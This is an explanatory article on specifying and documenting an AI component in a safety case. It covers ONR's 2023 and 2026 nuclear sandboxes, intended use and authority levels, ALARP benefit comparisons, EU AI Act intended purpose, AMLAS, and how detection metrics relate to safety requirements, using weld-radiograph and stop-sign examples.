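# Specifying and documenting an AI component in a safety case: intended use, requirements, operating domain, data and training records

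## Safety cases, AI components and where the good-practice list came from

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Organisations in nuclear power, rail, aerospace, defence and medicine write them, often because a regulator or a standard requires one. Some of the systems they cover now include an AI component, a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of rules written by an engineer. Before anyone can argue that such a part is safe, its developers have to write down what it is and what it should do, which is harder than it sounds for a trained model. In 2023 two British regulators listed what to specify: the component's intended use, its functional requirements, the meaning of its data, its operating domain and its training approach.

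### Claims, arguments and evidence

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets licence conditions that require a nuclear site operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. *Safety cases*, ONR's June 2026 guide for its inspectors, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion that the operator must show to be true with appropriate confidence, for instance that nuclear fuel will contain its radioactive products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating experience. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

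A claim also needs a context, the conditions under which it holds, and it usually rests on assumptions, which the writer takes as true without proving them in the case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the arguments in a safety case hold only in the stated context.

An invented example illustrates these parts. A plant wants a trained model to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. The claim is that the model finds at least 90% of the defects that need repair. The evidence is a test in which it found all 29 such defects. The argument is that a model with a true detection rate of 90% or less would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so the test supports the claim at 95% confidence. The context is a particular type of weld and a particular X-ray machine. The assumptions are that the 29 defects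 are a fair sample of those the plant will meet, and that the radiographer identified them correctly. If the plant switches to a different X-ray machine, the test no longer supports the claim, even though the arithmetic is still correct.

Many safety cases show this structure in a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the standard notation that Paterson and colleagues use, a claim is a "goal", an item of evidence is a "solution", and a "strategy" explains how the writer breaks a goal into smaller ones. Context, assumptions and justifications have their own symbols. The other common notation, claims, arguments and evidence (CAE), serves much the same purpose with fewer symbols. ONR prescribes neither and tells inspectors not to insist on one.

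In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found serious faults in the aircraft's safety case and endorsed a list of safety-case traps drawn up by Tim Kelly of the University of York. One is the "illusion of pictures", in which an elaborate diagram gives both its makers and its readers more confidence than the argument justifies.

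### Supervised learning and the missing design

Developers build models like the weld-reading one through supervised learning. They collect *n* examples, each a pair (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) of an input, such as an image, and the label a person has given it, such as "crack". They assume that some unknown function *f* gives the right label for every possible input, and they look for a function *h* that approximates it. A training algorithm searches for *h* by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a "loss", which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. The aim is generalisation, which means that *h* also works on inputs that were not among the examples. This is hard because one frame of high-definition video holds about 6.2 million values, so any collection of examples covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images.

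In ordinary software, an engineer turns a written requirement into a design and then into code, so a reviewer can find the lines that implement it. A reviewer can't do this with a trained model, because its parameters came out of an optimisation and none of them corresponds to a requirement. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, traces the difficulty back to the requirement itself. People turn to AI for tasks, such as spotting a person in an image, where nobody can write down the correct output for every input. If they could, they could probably build the function without AI. The written requirement therefore stays general, and the training data become the real specification.

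A developer who finds an error in the model has to change the data or the algorithm and retrain, rather than correct a faulty line of code. Retraining may change the model's behaviour on every other input. Testing also gives less assurance than usual, because there are so many possible inputs and the output can change unexpectedly on an input that lies between two the model handled correctly.

An assessor with no design to read has to rely much more on the statement of the model's purpose, the requirements, the data and the account of how the developers trained it. Adelard therefore wants particular attention paid to configuration control, the rules that fix which version of each item is in use, so that the developers could reproduce the final system if they had to. An assessor can learn from good records how the model was developed, but not why it gives a particular answer, and Adelard doubts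 that good process improves safety as much for AI components as it does for conventional software.

### The 2023 sandbox

Before the list appeared, ONR commissioned research from Adelard, which judged the regulator's safety principles strong but thought the guidance beneath them would need interpretation before anyone could apply it to AI. In March 2022, ONR and the Advanced Nuclear Skills and Innovation Campus convened an expert panel, which advised looking at specific applications rather than AI in general. Panel members then proposed examples, scored them and kept two.

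Those two went into a regulatory sandbox, where regulators and companies work out together how one might justify a new technology, before any company asks for permission to use it. ONR ran it with the Environment Agency, which regulates the environmental side of nuclear sites, and they describe it in *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* (2023). According to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* (2023), it was the world's first sandbox in nuclear regulation.

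The first application concerned the structural integrity of components such as pressure vessels and pipes. Human inspectors, with help from modelling, detect around 90% of defects. The AI would use plant data to guide them, either as an adviser that recommends where to inspect or as a "supervisor" whose output alone could justify skipping an inspection. The second was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material that technicians now handle themselves. The AI would either steer a human operator's movements away from collisions or run the whole task while a person watched remotely.

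Participants rewrote the statements of both applications before the detailed discussions began. They worried that the first was too broad, and they found the second too loosely defined and too simple to teach them much. This is slight evidence that specialists need a fairly exact statement of use before they can discuss safety productively.

Adelard, paid by an industry forum, wrote a mock case for each application for the participants to debate. The top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Two claims supported it: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, and that the system meets them initially and in the future. A side-claim linked these to the top claim by stating that a system that satisfies the requirements is acceptable. The argument therefore depends heavily on the requirements, because a system can meet all of them and still be dangerous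 if the people who wrote them left something out.

The participants then chose four topics per application for closer study. For structural integrity, these included phased deployment and operator competence. For the glovebox, they included the design of the wider system and the handover from AI to human. The two sets overlapped so little that the regulators came to favour broad principles over detailed rules.

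### The list and its standing

The list itself takes up three sentences of the 2023 report, under the heading of developing the system that contains the AI. ONR and the Environment Agency present it as part of the normal good practice of engineering, operation and safety management. They wrote it as running prose. Set out item by item, it asks for:

- the intended use and benefits of the AI component
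- its functional requirements
- its data definition
- a clear specification of its operating domain
- an approach to training that the developers define robustly and record in clear requirements

The passage does not define these terms, give a format for the statements or provide a test of when a statement is good enough. Developers who want these have to find them in other sources.

The list's legal standing is modest. The regulators describe the report's contents as findings, not formal regulatory positions, and acknowledge that two applications give a narrow view. British nuclear law largely sets goals for operators without prescribing how to meet them. Inspectors look to established good practice when judging whether an operator has met those goals, but in 2023 the regulators said that little existed for AI. No rule requires an operator to work through the five items as such, although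 an operator who skipped them would still have to produce an adequate safety case another way.

Formal guidance was still at an early stage in mid-2026. ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint principles in 2024, which World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* describes as high-level. In its June 2026 guide, ONR asks that a safety case make clear where and how its writers used AI, for example in drafting text or in safety analysis, and that the operator oversee the results. ONR calls these initial expectations, pending a revision of its main safety principles. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes AI standards as too immature to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems, and places the nuclear industry early in the first phase of its recommended programme.

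The better reason to take the list seriously is that most of it is ordinary engineering practice. An engineer would expect a statement of purpose, requirements and operating conditions for a pump. The main additions are the items on data and training, which are included because a trained model gets its behaviour from them.

### The 2026 follow-up

ONR led a second project from September 2025 to March 2026, with money from the government's AI Capability Fund. ONR (2026) announced the results in May and reported more than 20 participants from ten organisations. The scope was narrower than in 2023. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) limits it to supervised-learning models that perform a single task and stop learning after training.

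Four nuclear operators supplied the applications, which ONR grouped into two use cases. In the first, one AI component sorts X-ray images of welds into "cleared" and "with defects", and another sorts the defects into acceptable ones and ones that need action. A radiographer would check only a sample of these decisions. The target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detection at 95% confidence. The second involves nuclear waste. One version films drops of radioactive sludge and uses their change of shape to work out how runny the sludge is, so that an operator can decide how far to fill a storage container. Another visually identifies particular items so that the plant can separate intermediate-level from low-level waste.

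The questions in the mock cases were again whether the requirements were sufficiently defined, and whether the system met them initially and would continue to do so. Requirements for the AI component were a topic for close study in both use cases. ONR says that incomplete requirements leave a risk assessment without a clear reference point and make it difficult to say what would count as a failure. This judgement came from workshops, not a measured comparison, but it is consistent with Adelard's analysis of how these models differ from ordinary software.

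ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposed concepts would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework, but said that whether either could meet the safety requirements would depend on detailed design and execution. The 2026 report carries a disclaimer similar to its predecessor's and describes good practice for AI in the nuclear sector as still "to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". ONR planned a handbook on sandboxing for the end of 2026 and a review with its partners in early 2027.

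### The component and the system around it

Both projects depend on a distinction between the AI component and the system that contains it. A diagram in the 2023 report shows the component as a small box inside a larger one that represents the system, and one of the system's functions is to protect people and the environment when the component fails.

Waste sorting shows why the difference matters, because the model's accuracy figure does not show what else the system needs. The model in ONR's second use case detects about 80% of the items it should. In the present manual process, people inspect the waste and then check it for gamma radiation. This process sends no items to the wrong category, and the operator wants to keep that record. The model cannot do this alone, so the proposed system adds a non-AI gamma detector to verify the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. On that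 description, the detector would catch a wrong pick but not an item the model overlooked, so the safety case would need something further for overlooked items.

The glovebox workshop took the same approach further. ONR and the Environment Agency report that the key engineering change for autonomous operation would be to replace the glovebox with a containment strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm might exert in a fault. A bad movement could still spill material inside but could no longer break the enclosure, so the safety case would need less evidence about the model.

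A writer therefore has to say whether each statement describes the component or the whole system. The five-item list is not entirely clear on this. It attaches intended use, requirements and data to "any AI component", but then refers to the component's operating domain, with a note in brackets that this means the whole system.

### AMLAS

The most developed method for turning such a list into a safety case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. ONR's partners studied it in a workshop during the 2026 project. Paterson and colleagues set out six stages:

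1. Scoping: describe the component, its system and its environment, and allocate safety requirements to it.
2. Requirements: translate those into measurable conditions on a model.
3. Data: specify, collect and check the data.
4. Learning: train candidate models and select one.
5. Verification: test the selected model independently of its developers.
6. Deployment: integrate the model into the system and monitor it.

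Each stage has a template argument in GSN, which the developers fill in with their own details. The team works through the stages alongside development and returns to an earlier stage if a result is poor. The regulators' five items belong mostly to the first four stages.

Researchers, including some who developed the method, have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and to a tool that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability" from this work and were still evaluating the method in 2025. They list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify, on safety grounds, the desired properties of the data. They also say AMLAS covers only the component, so a developer has to combine it with guidance on the safety of the whole system.

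The method is also limited mainly to conventional models, such as the neural networks that classify images, and excludes generative AI such as large language models. The sepsis tool did use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of labels, but a proper extension beyond supervised learning remains future work. ONR's 2026 project had much the same limits, and neither includes a worked example of a language model in a safety-related system.

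## Intended use and expected benefit

The 2023 list begins with the intended use and benefits of the AI component. The intended use is the component's stated purpose, which covers its task, its users, the decision its output is used to make, and its authority over that decision. Developers need this before they can write the other statements. For example, they can't set a detection rate for a weld-reading model until they know whether a radiographer will also read the film.

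The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission call a thorough description of intended use good practice, because later analyses and design decisions depend on it. Their joint principles, *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024), suggest describing the capability that the AI should provide, how the work divides between AI and people, any new roles this creates, how people interact with the AI and whether they can intervene. For a safety case, it is convenient to arrange this as six parts:

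- the task, meaning what the component receives and what it returns
- the users and the training they need
- the people whom an error could harm
- the decision that the output feeds, and what else feeds it
- the component's authority over that decision
- the uses that the writer excludes

An AI system's output may put people at risk indirectly, through several steps. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a reactor's turbine and recommends dropping some tasks. The turbine is not a safety system, but with less maintenance it may shut down unexpectedly more often, and the resulting reactor shutdowns put extra demand on the protection system. A task description that said only "recommends turbine maintenance" would omit this risk.

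### Levels of authority

ONR and the Environment Agency distinguish three levels of authority. An advisory AI provides one input to a human decision, a supervisory AI makes decisions that a person checks, and an autonomous AI acts without a check. Their report also uses "supervisory" for an AI whose output alone can cancel an inspection and for one that monitors a human operator's movements. Because the label is ambiguous, it is safer to state who checks what, and when.

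Adelard divides the scale of AI autonomy into information, advice, limited control and full autonomy. An operator can usually verify information against another source, although an omission is hard to notice. Advice is harder to check because the operator can't see the reasons for it. Under limited control, the AI might move a single valve within a preset range, and an operator can veto the move. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for the first three levels before attempting full autonomy.

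A human check reduces risk only if the person has time to make it. The three regulators therefore divide applications with serious consequences by whether people can verify the output in a reasonable time before anyone acts on it. A radiographer with ten minutes for a film has time to check the output, but an operator with two seconds to veto a valve movement probably doesn't.

The acceptable level of authority also depends on what happens if the AI is wrong. In the 2023 workshops, ONR thought machine learning could inform automated processes for structures of low safety significance, but would be difficult to use as a primary argument for the most significant ones. The same tool with the same authority might therefore be acceptable for one weld but not for another.

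### Related terms in law

The European Union's AI Act has a similar term, "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because sales material is included, a brochure that describes more uses than the manual can broaden the intended purpose. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider may be unfamiliar with the plant where the system is used, but in a nuclear safety case the site operator has to justify the use at that plant.

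American medical device law separates intended use from indications for use, which a safety case usually combines. The intended use is the device's general purpose, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram. The indications for use are the disease or condition the device addresses and the patients it is for, such as breast cancer screening in women over 40. For a weld tool, the equivalent would be the types of weld and material, which a safety case mostly covers under the operating domain. European medical device law uses the term "intended purpose", defined with reference to the manufacturer's labels, instructions and sales material.

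*Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the AI Act, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Excluding a use in the documentation doesn't make it any less likely. If a tool saves time when radiographers look only at the places it marks, some of them will probably do that even if the manual forbids it.

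### A tool that reads weld radiographs

The summary of ONR's 2026 weld application shows how easily a description of an AI's authority can become inconsistent. In one part, a radiographer reviews every film on which the AI finds an actionable defect, and only periodically reviews the cleared films. In another, the radiographer reviews only a sample of the AI's decisions. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiographer's time under the first arrangement, whereas many false alarms could lead to the repair of sound welds under the second. The inconsistency is understandable in a concept still under discussion, but a safety case would have to specify which arrangement applies.

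An invented example shows the difference between a vague statement and a usable one. The vague version is: "The tool uses AI to help radiographers inspect welds more safely and efficiently." A reader can't tell from "help" whether a person still reads each film, and "safely and efficiently" gives nobody anything to test. A usable version for a tool that acts as a second reader might be:

- Task: the tool takes a digital radiograph of a pipe weld and marks any pore, wormhole or lack of fusion that it classes as needing repair.
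- Users: qualified radiographers who have trained on examples of the tool's errors.
- People at risk: workers and members of the public whom a leak of radioactive material could reach.
- Decision: whether to accept or repair the weld, based on the radiographer's reading and the tool's marks.
- Authority: advisory. The radiographer reads every film and records a result before seeing the marks. A mark prompts a second look, and the radiographer makes the final decision.
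- Excluded uses: clearing a film that no radiographer has read, or shortening the time allowed for each film.
- Expected benefit: fewer missed defects than when one radiographer works alone.

Now suppose the plant uses the tool to save labour. The tool reads the films first. A radiographer then reviews every film it marks and a sample of those it clears, and the plant accepts the rest. The tool is now the sole reader of most cleared films, so several requirements change even though the model is the same.

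| Matter | Tool as second reader | Tool as sole reader of most cleared films |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | It must find defects that radiographers miss | It must meet the plant's detection standard alone |
| Poor-quality films | The radiographer can reject them | The system must recognise and reject them |
| Monitoring | Every film allows a comparison with a person | The operator needs a sampling plan |
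| Loss of the tool | Inspection continues at the old standard | Inspection stops unless radiographers can take over |
| Human skill | Radiographers practise daily | The operator must arrange practice |

ONR and the Environment Agency want a hazard analysis for each mode in which an operator might deploy a system, including side effects such as loss of skills. Where a failure could have serious consequences, they also advise analysts to assume that the AI component fails. If the tool is the second reader, the radiographer's own reading could still catch a defect, provided that the tool has not made the radiographer less careful. If the tool is the sole reader, analysts would assume that a defect gets through and ask what else would prevent or contain a leak.

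ONR reports that the developers trained and tested the models in its weld application only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how many defects a model finds, but not how often it marks a sound weld as defective. Without that figure, nobody can work out how many films the tool would clear or how much labour it would save. The requirements have to specify the right balance between false alarms and misses.

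### Why the list pairs use with benefit

British nuclear operators must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They have to take any further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Showing that an AI component is tolerably safe is therefore not enough, because a conventional option might be safer at a reasonable cost. ONR and the Environment Agency want the benefits of AI to be clear at the outset and compared with those of more traditional techniques as part of the decision.

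The comparison starts with some preference for conventional technology. The three regulators cite engineering standards that favour the simplest suitable technology, because engineers can analyse its failures more completely. They accept that AI can still be the better choice. In a glovebox, for example, the risk that a robot damages the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that operators avoid.

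Adelard sorts the possible benefits into three kinds:

- New functionality: the AI does something that neither people nor conventional software could practicably do. The gains may be largest here, but operators may have no other way to tell when the AI is wrong.
- Improved performance: the AI does an existing task better. If a conventional system already does the task adequately and reliably, showing that the AI reduces risk to ALARP may be difficult. Adelard thinks a marginal gain on some inputs is unlikely to be enough, particularly if the AI adds significant new ways to fail.
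- Automation: the AI takes over a person's task, for instance to avoid a radiation dose. The case is weak if recovering from a failure is much more dangerous than the original task.

The weld tool could fall under improved performance or automation, depending on its authority. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose that radiographers and the tool each find 90% of the defects that need repair, that their errors are independent, and that nobody dismisses a correct finding. Suppose also that when the tool reads alone, a radiographer reviews a random tenth of the films it clears.

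| Arrangement | Defects missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One radiographer | 100 |
| Two radiographers | 10 |
| One radiographer, with the tool as second reader | 10 |
| Tool alone, with a one-in-ten sample of cleared films | 91 |

In the last row, the tool misses 100 defects. A radiographer sees about 10 of those in the sample and finds 9. Sampling helps show that the tool has got worse, but it catches few individual misses.

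The last arrangement looks cheaper and slightly safer than the operator's present practice of using one radiographer. However, using either the same AI tool or another radiographer as a second reader would lead to far fewer missed defects. The operator would have to explain why neither option was reasonably practicable, probably by citing the cost of reading every film and the other layers of protection against a leak.

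Assuming that errors are independent overstates the performance of the arrangements with two readers, because a faint crack may be hard for both a person and a model to see. If every reader missed the same defects, all four arrangements would miss 100 defects. A claim that a second reader helps therefore needs a test on defects that radiographers have missed, as well as an overall detection rate.

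Most of the benefits that ONR quantifies for its 2026 applications are financial. It estimates about £20 million for the weld tool on a typical new-build project, and cites an estimate of more than £400 million for sorting and segregating waste. These figures matter to an ALARP argument because they estimate what the operator would give up by choosing another option, but they aren't evidence that the AI reduces risk. ONR wants the comparison of options to cover the system's whole lifetime, and acknowledges that real-world data to support it is often limited. For now, a careful writer would state the expected benefit as a prediction and say which trial results would confirm or refute it.

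### When an advisory tool starts to decide

Users can come to rely on a tool more than its use statement allows. The three regulators describe a person who stops monitoring a system because it usually works well, and so is no longer an effective backup. According to Adelard, users may rely too much on a tool because they overestimate what it can do, lack confidence in their own ability at a complex task, carry over trust from easy examples to difficult ones, or keep trusting it after it has become less accurate. Conversely, users tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. Adelard gives no rates for either problem in nuclear work, so an operator would have to measure them on its own site.

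For the weld tool, let *t* be the share of defects that the tool fails to mark, and *r* the share of those unmarked defects that the radiographer also misses. If the radiographer accepts every correct mark, the two together miss *t* × *r* of all defects. With careful, independent reading, both values are 0.1 and the pair miss 1%. If the radiographer relaxes and *r* rises to 0.5, they miss 5%. If the radiographer stops looking at unmarked areas, *r* is 1 and they miss 10%, the same as the tool alone. If the tool finds only 80% of defects, complete reliance on it raises the misses to 20%, double the 10% that the radiographer missed without the tool.

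Workplace rules can encourage users to defer to the AI. The 2023 sandbox participants wanted users to start with what ONR and the Environment Agency call "a spirit of distrust", but expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling the AI. If only disagreement requires an explanation, a busy radiographer has a reason to agree. The expected benefit can add to the pressure. Adelard observes that companies may adopt AI to increase throughput or to employ less skilled staff, which leaves users with less time or knowledge to catch its errors.

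Calling the tool "advisory" is therefore a claim about how radiographers behave, and it needs evidence. It helps to have radiographers record a result before they see the tool's marks, because the operator can then compare their unaided readings over time. The operator could also insert films with defects that the tool is known to miss, and count how many the radiographers find. If *r* rises above an agreed limit, the operator should restore the independent reading or reassess the tool as a sole reader.

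### A statement narrowed on paper

Writers also have reasons to understate what a component is for. The EU AI Act imposes much heavier obligations for high-risk systems, and a system's intended purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system can't be high-risk under the Act's Annex III if its purpose matches none of the uses listed there, such as recruitment. A provider could be tempted to write a harmless purpose and sell the system for a riskier one.

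The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, are meant to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class just by disclaiming high-risk uses. The AI governance company Enzai quotes a paragraph under which "merely asserting" an exclusion in the terms of service is insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The law firm DLA Piper reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed, multi-purpose systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider consistently excludes them across all relevant documents. According to Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's risk class either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. In a nuclear safety case, however, a reviewer can make a large difference, because the case assesses the risk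 of a particular arrangement.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or the non-safety aspects of quality control.

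Suppose a supplier built a weld-reading tool into a product that these rules cover and described it as a time-saver for quality control. The supplier could argue that the tool has no safety purpose, but it would still have to address the part of the definition about failure, because a missed crack can cause a leak whatever the tool's stated purpose. The failure test also seems better for a safety case, because it starts from the consequences of an error. The EU's high-risk obligations won't apply until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2028 for components of regulated products, so there is no enforcement record to show how well either safeguard works.

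Narrowing a statement of intended use is often legitimate. A plant that confines the weld tool to one type of pipe reduces the risk if staff know the limit and the software rejects films of other types. An assessor can check whether the exclusion has any effect in practice by asking what would change at the plant if someone deleted it.

### Who bears the responsibility

A fair objection to detailed use statements is that each exclusion gives the supplier another way to blame the user. If the manual requires an independent reading of every film but the schedule allows only 30 seconds for each reading, a radiographer who misses a crack has broken the rules, and the supplier and the manager who set the schedule can cite the manual in their defence.

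Developers usually respond with misuse analysis, in which they list the ways people are likely to depart from the intended use and treat each one as a hazard to design against, instead of merely forbidding it. The weld tool's software, for example, could hide its marks until the radiographer has recorded a result, and report unusually short reading times to someone other than the line manager.

EU law takes this approach in at least one area. The July 2026 regulation bans AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers providers who never intended that use, if it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and they have not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, points out that a user organisation that repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use listed in Annex III takes on the provider's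 obligations.

Under British nuclear law, an operator can't transfer its legal accountability to a supplier by contract, although ONR accepts that operators may delegate some governance tasks. ONR expects the operator to understand how a bought-in component fails and to judge whether it is adequate. This protects the individual radiographer to some extent, because the operator can't answer ONR simply by citing the manual. The operator is also responsible for every exclusion its supplier writes, and has to check that staff can comply with each one under real working conditions.

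Misuse analysis covers only the misuses that someone thought of, and the organisation doing the analysis often has an interest in keeping the list short. The statement of expected benefit is a partial check on this. If a plant justifies the tool by the hours it will save, it can foresee pressure to skip the independent reading, and the analysis should include that pressure.

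## Functional and safety requirements

The component's functional requirements, the second item on the regulators' list, state what the component must do with its inputs. For a model that detects road signs, one might be "For each camera image, return the position of every stop sign." This requirement doesn't specify how often the model may miss a sign or how far off a position may be. Those limits have to come from an analysis of what would happen on the road if the model made these errors.

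Engineers write safety requirements at two levels. They derive system safety requirements from hazard analysis and state them without reference to any technology, so the same requirements would apply to a trained model or a conventional program. They then restate these as ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on a trained model. AMLAS expects ML safety requirements to cover at least performance, meaning how well the model must do its task, and robustness, meaning the range of conditions over which it must do so.

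Deriving an AI component's requirements from the system's safety requirements is difficult, and there is little guidance on how to do it. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) warn in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* that traditional methods may not suit components that learn from data. Pai (2025) writes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that current aviation guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety objective, or which metrics to use.

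### From a missed sign to a number

Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with a self-driving car that must obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign, enters a junction at speed and hits another vehicle. They derive a limit on misses in four steps:

1. Decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
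2. Divide by the number of stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles. This gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign.
3. Work out how many video frames will show each sign, and how many detections the car's decision software needs before it acts.
4. Work out how far away the car must detect the sign, from its maximum speed and its worst-case braking.

The paper gives no figures for these steps, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose a careful driver misses one stop sign in 10,000 miles and passes 500 signs in every 1,000 miles. The driver then misses 1 in 5,000 signs, and the car should miss no more than that.

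A similar example shows the fourth step with numbers. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require a car to identify pedestrians from 50 metres away. They assume the car travels at 60 km/h and loses 20 km/h per second when braking comfortably. They put its stopping distance at about 50 metres, but a car that slows steadily from 60 km/h to a stop in three seconds covers only 25. The requirement is therefore more cautious than it looks, because it leaves another 25 metres, or 1.5 seconds, for the car to detect the pedestrian and decide to stop.

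For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements:

- SR1: the detector correctly detects any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: the probability of detecting a stop sign that does not exist is less than 1% in each frame.
- SR3: the detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

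SR2 matters because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. SR3 matters at complicated junctions, where a sign in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong road.

Paterson and colleagues then translate all three into a single performance requirement, MLR1, that the model's mean average precision for stop signs be at least 0.90. A robustness requirement, MLR2, applies the same minimum across stated ranges of weather, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign.

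### What the metrics measure

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. To mark its work, testers compare each box *D* with the "ground truth" box *G* that a person has drawn. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out the usual definitions. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover:

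IoU = |*D* ∩ *G*| / |*D* ∪ *G*|

Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not touch score 0. Testers usually count a detection as correct, a true positive (TP), if its IoU is above 0.5 or 0.7. A box with no matching object is a false positive (FP), and an object with no matching box is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

If there are 100 signs and the detector draws 110 boxes, of which 95 are correct, its recall is 95% and its precision is 86%.

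Both figures depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. With a lower threshold, the software usually finds more signs but also makes more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarises performance over all thresholds. Testers plot precision against recall as the threshold changes and take the area under the curve, AP = ∫ *P*(*R*) d*R*. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the types of object. MLR1 concerns only stop signs, so its mAP is the AP for stop signs.

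### Whether 0.90 is enough

A mean average precision of 0.90 doesn't guarantee that a detector meets SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 signs with no false detections but can't find the other ten at any threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as 0 beyond that, so its AP is 0.90. It meets MLR1 but fails the 95% requirement.

The metric also does not account for distance. Nearby signs are large in the image and easy to find, so a test set with many of them can hide poor performance at 80 metres. Gauerhof and colleagues measured how size affects pedestrian detection, using a miss rate averaged over a range of false-alarm rates. The miss rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall, but 47% for those of 50 to 75 pixels and 8% for those of 100 to 200 pixels.

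SR2 raises a different problem, because precision depends on the proportion of frames that contain a sign. A detector might find the stop sign in 95% of frames that have one and report a false sign in 1% of frames that don't. In a test set with 500 frames of each kind, it makes 475 correct detections and 5 false ones, so its precision is 99%. On the road, perhaps only 100 frames in 10,000 show a stop sign. The same detector then makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, and its precision is 49%. A precision figure is therefore weak evidence that the detector meets SR2 unless the test set has the same mix of frames as the road.

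IoU is difficult to use for SR3 because it compares areas in an image rather than distances in metres. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from the size of its bounding box. A box 1.41 times the correct width and height can still have an IoU of 0.5, but it would make a sign 80 metres away seem to be 57 metres away. Keeping that error within 1.2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97. A car that measures distance with a laser scanner would not have this problem, so the right IoU threshold depends on the rest of the system.

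Paterson and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They say that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and that developers must show that their chosen mAP satisfies all three requirements, including by calculating real distances from the images. But developers could test a model directly against SR1, SR2 and SR3, and the mAP figure would then add nothing to the safety argument. It would be simpler to set a minimum recall for each of several distance bands, measured at the confidence threshold the car will use, a maximum rate of false detections per frame without a sign, and a maximum position error in metres. mAP would still be useful for comparing candidate models during training.

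An average can also hide poor robustness. If 10% of frames are foggy, a detector with 97% recall in clear weather and 77% in fog still reaches 95% overall. MLR2 helps only if the model must reach the figure separately in each condition.

### Errors that persist from frame to frame

SR1 limits missed frames, but the hazard is a missed sign. To get from one to the other, engineers have to assume something about how misses in successive frames are related. Suppose the car has ten frames in which to spot a sign, one detection is enough, and the model misses 5% of frames overall. SR1 permits all of the following:

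| How the misses occur | Probability of missing the sign in all ten frames |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | About 1 in 10 trillion (0.05¹⁰) |
| The model always misses 1% of signs, and misses the rest independently | About 1% |
| The model misses a sign in every frame or in none | 5% |

Under the invented limit of 1 missed sign in 5,000, the first detector is far better than necessary, the second misses 50 times as many signs as allowed, and the third misses 250 times as many.

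Real detectors are unlikely to behave like the first row. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that the cause of a missed detection, such as distance or an obstacle, usually persists into the next frame. In one recording, a laser-based detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed laser light. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5% would have calculated only an 11% chance that the car was still there. Allowing for persistent misses raised this to 87.5%.

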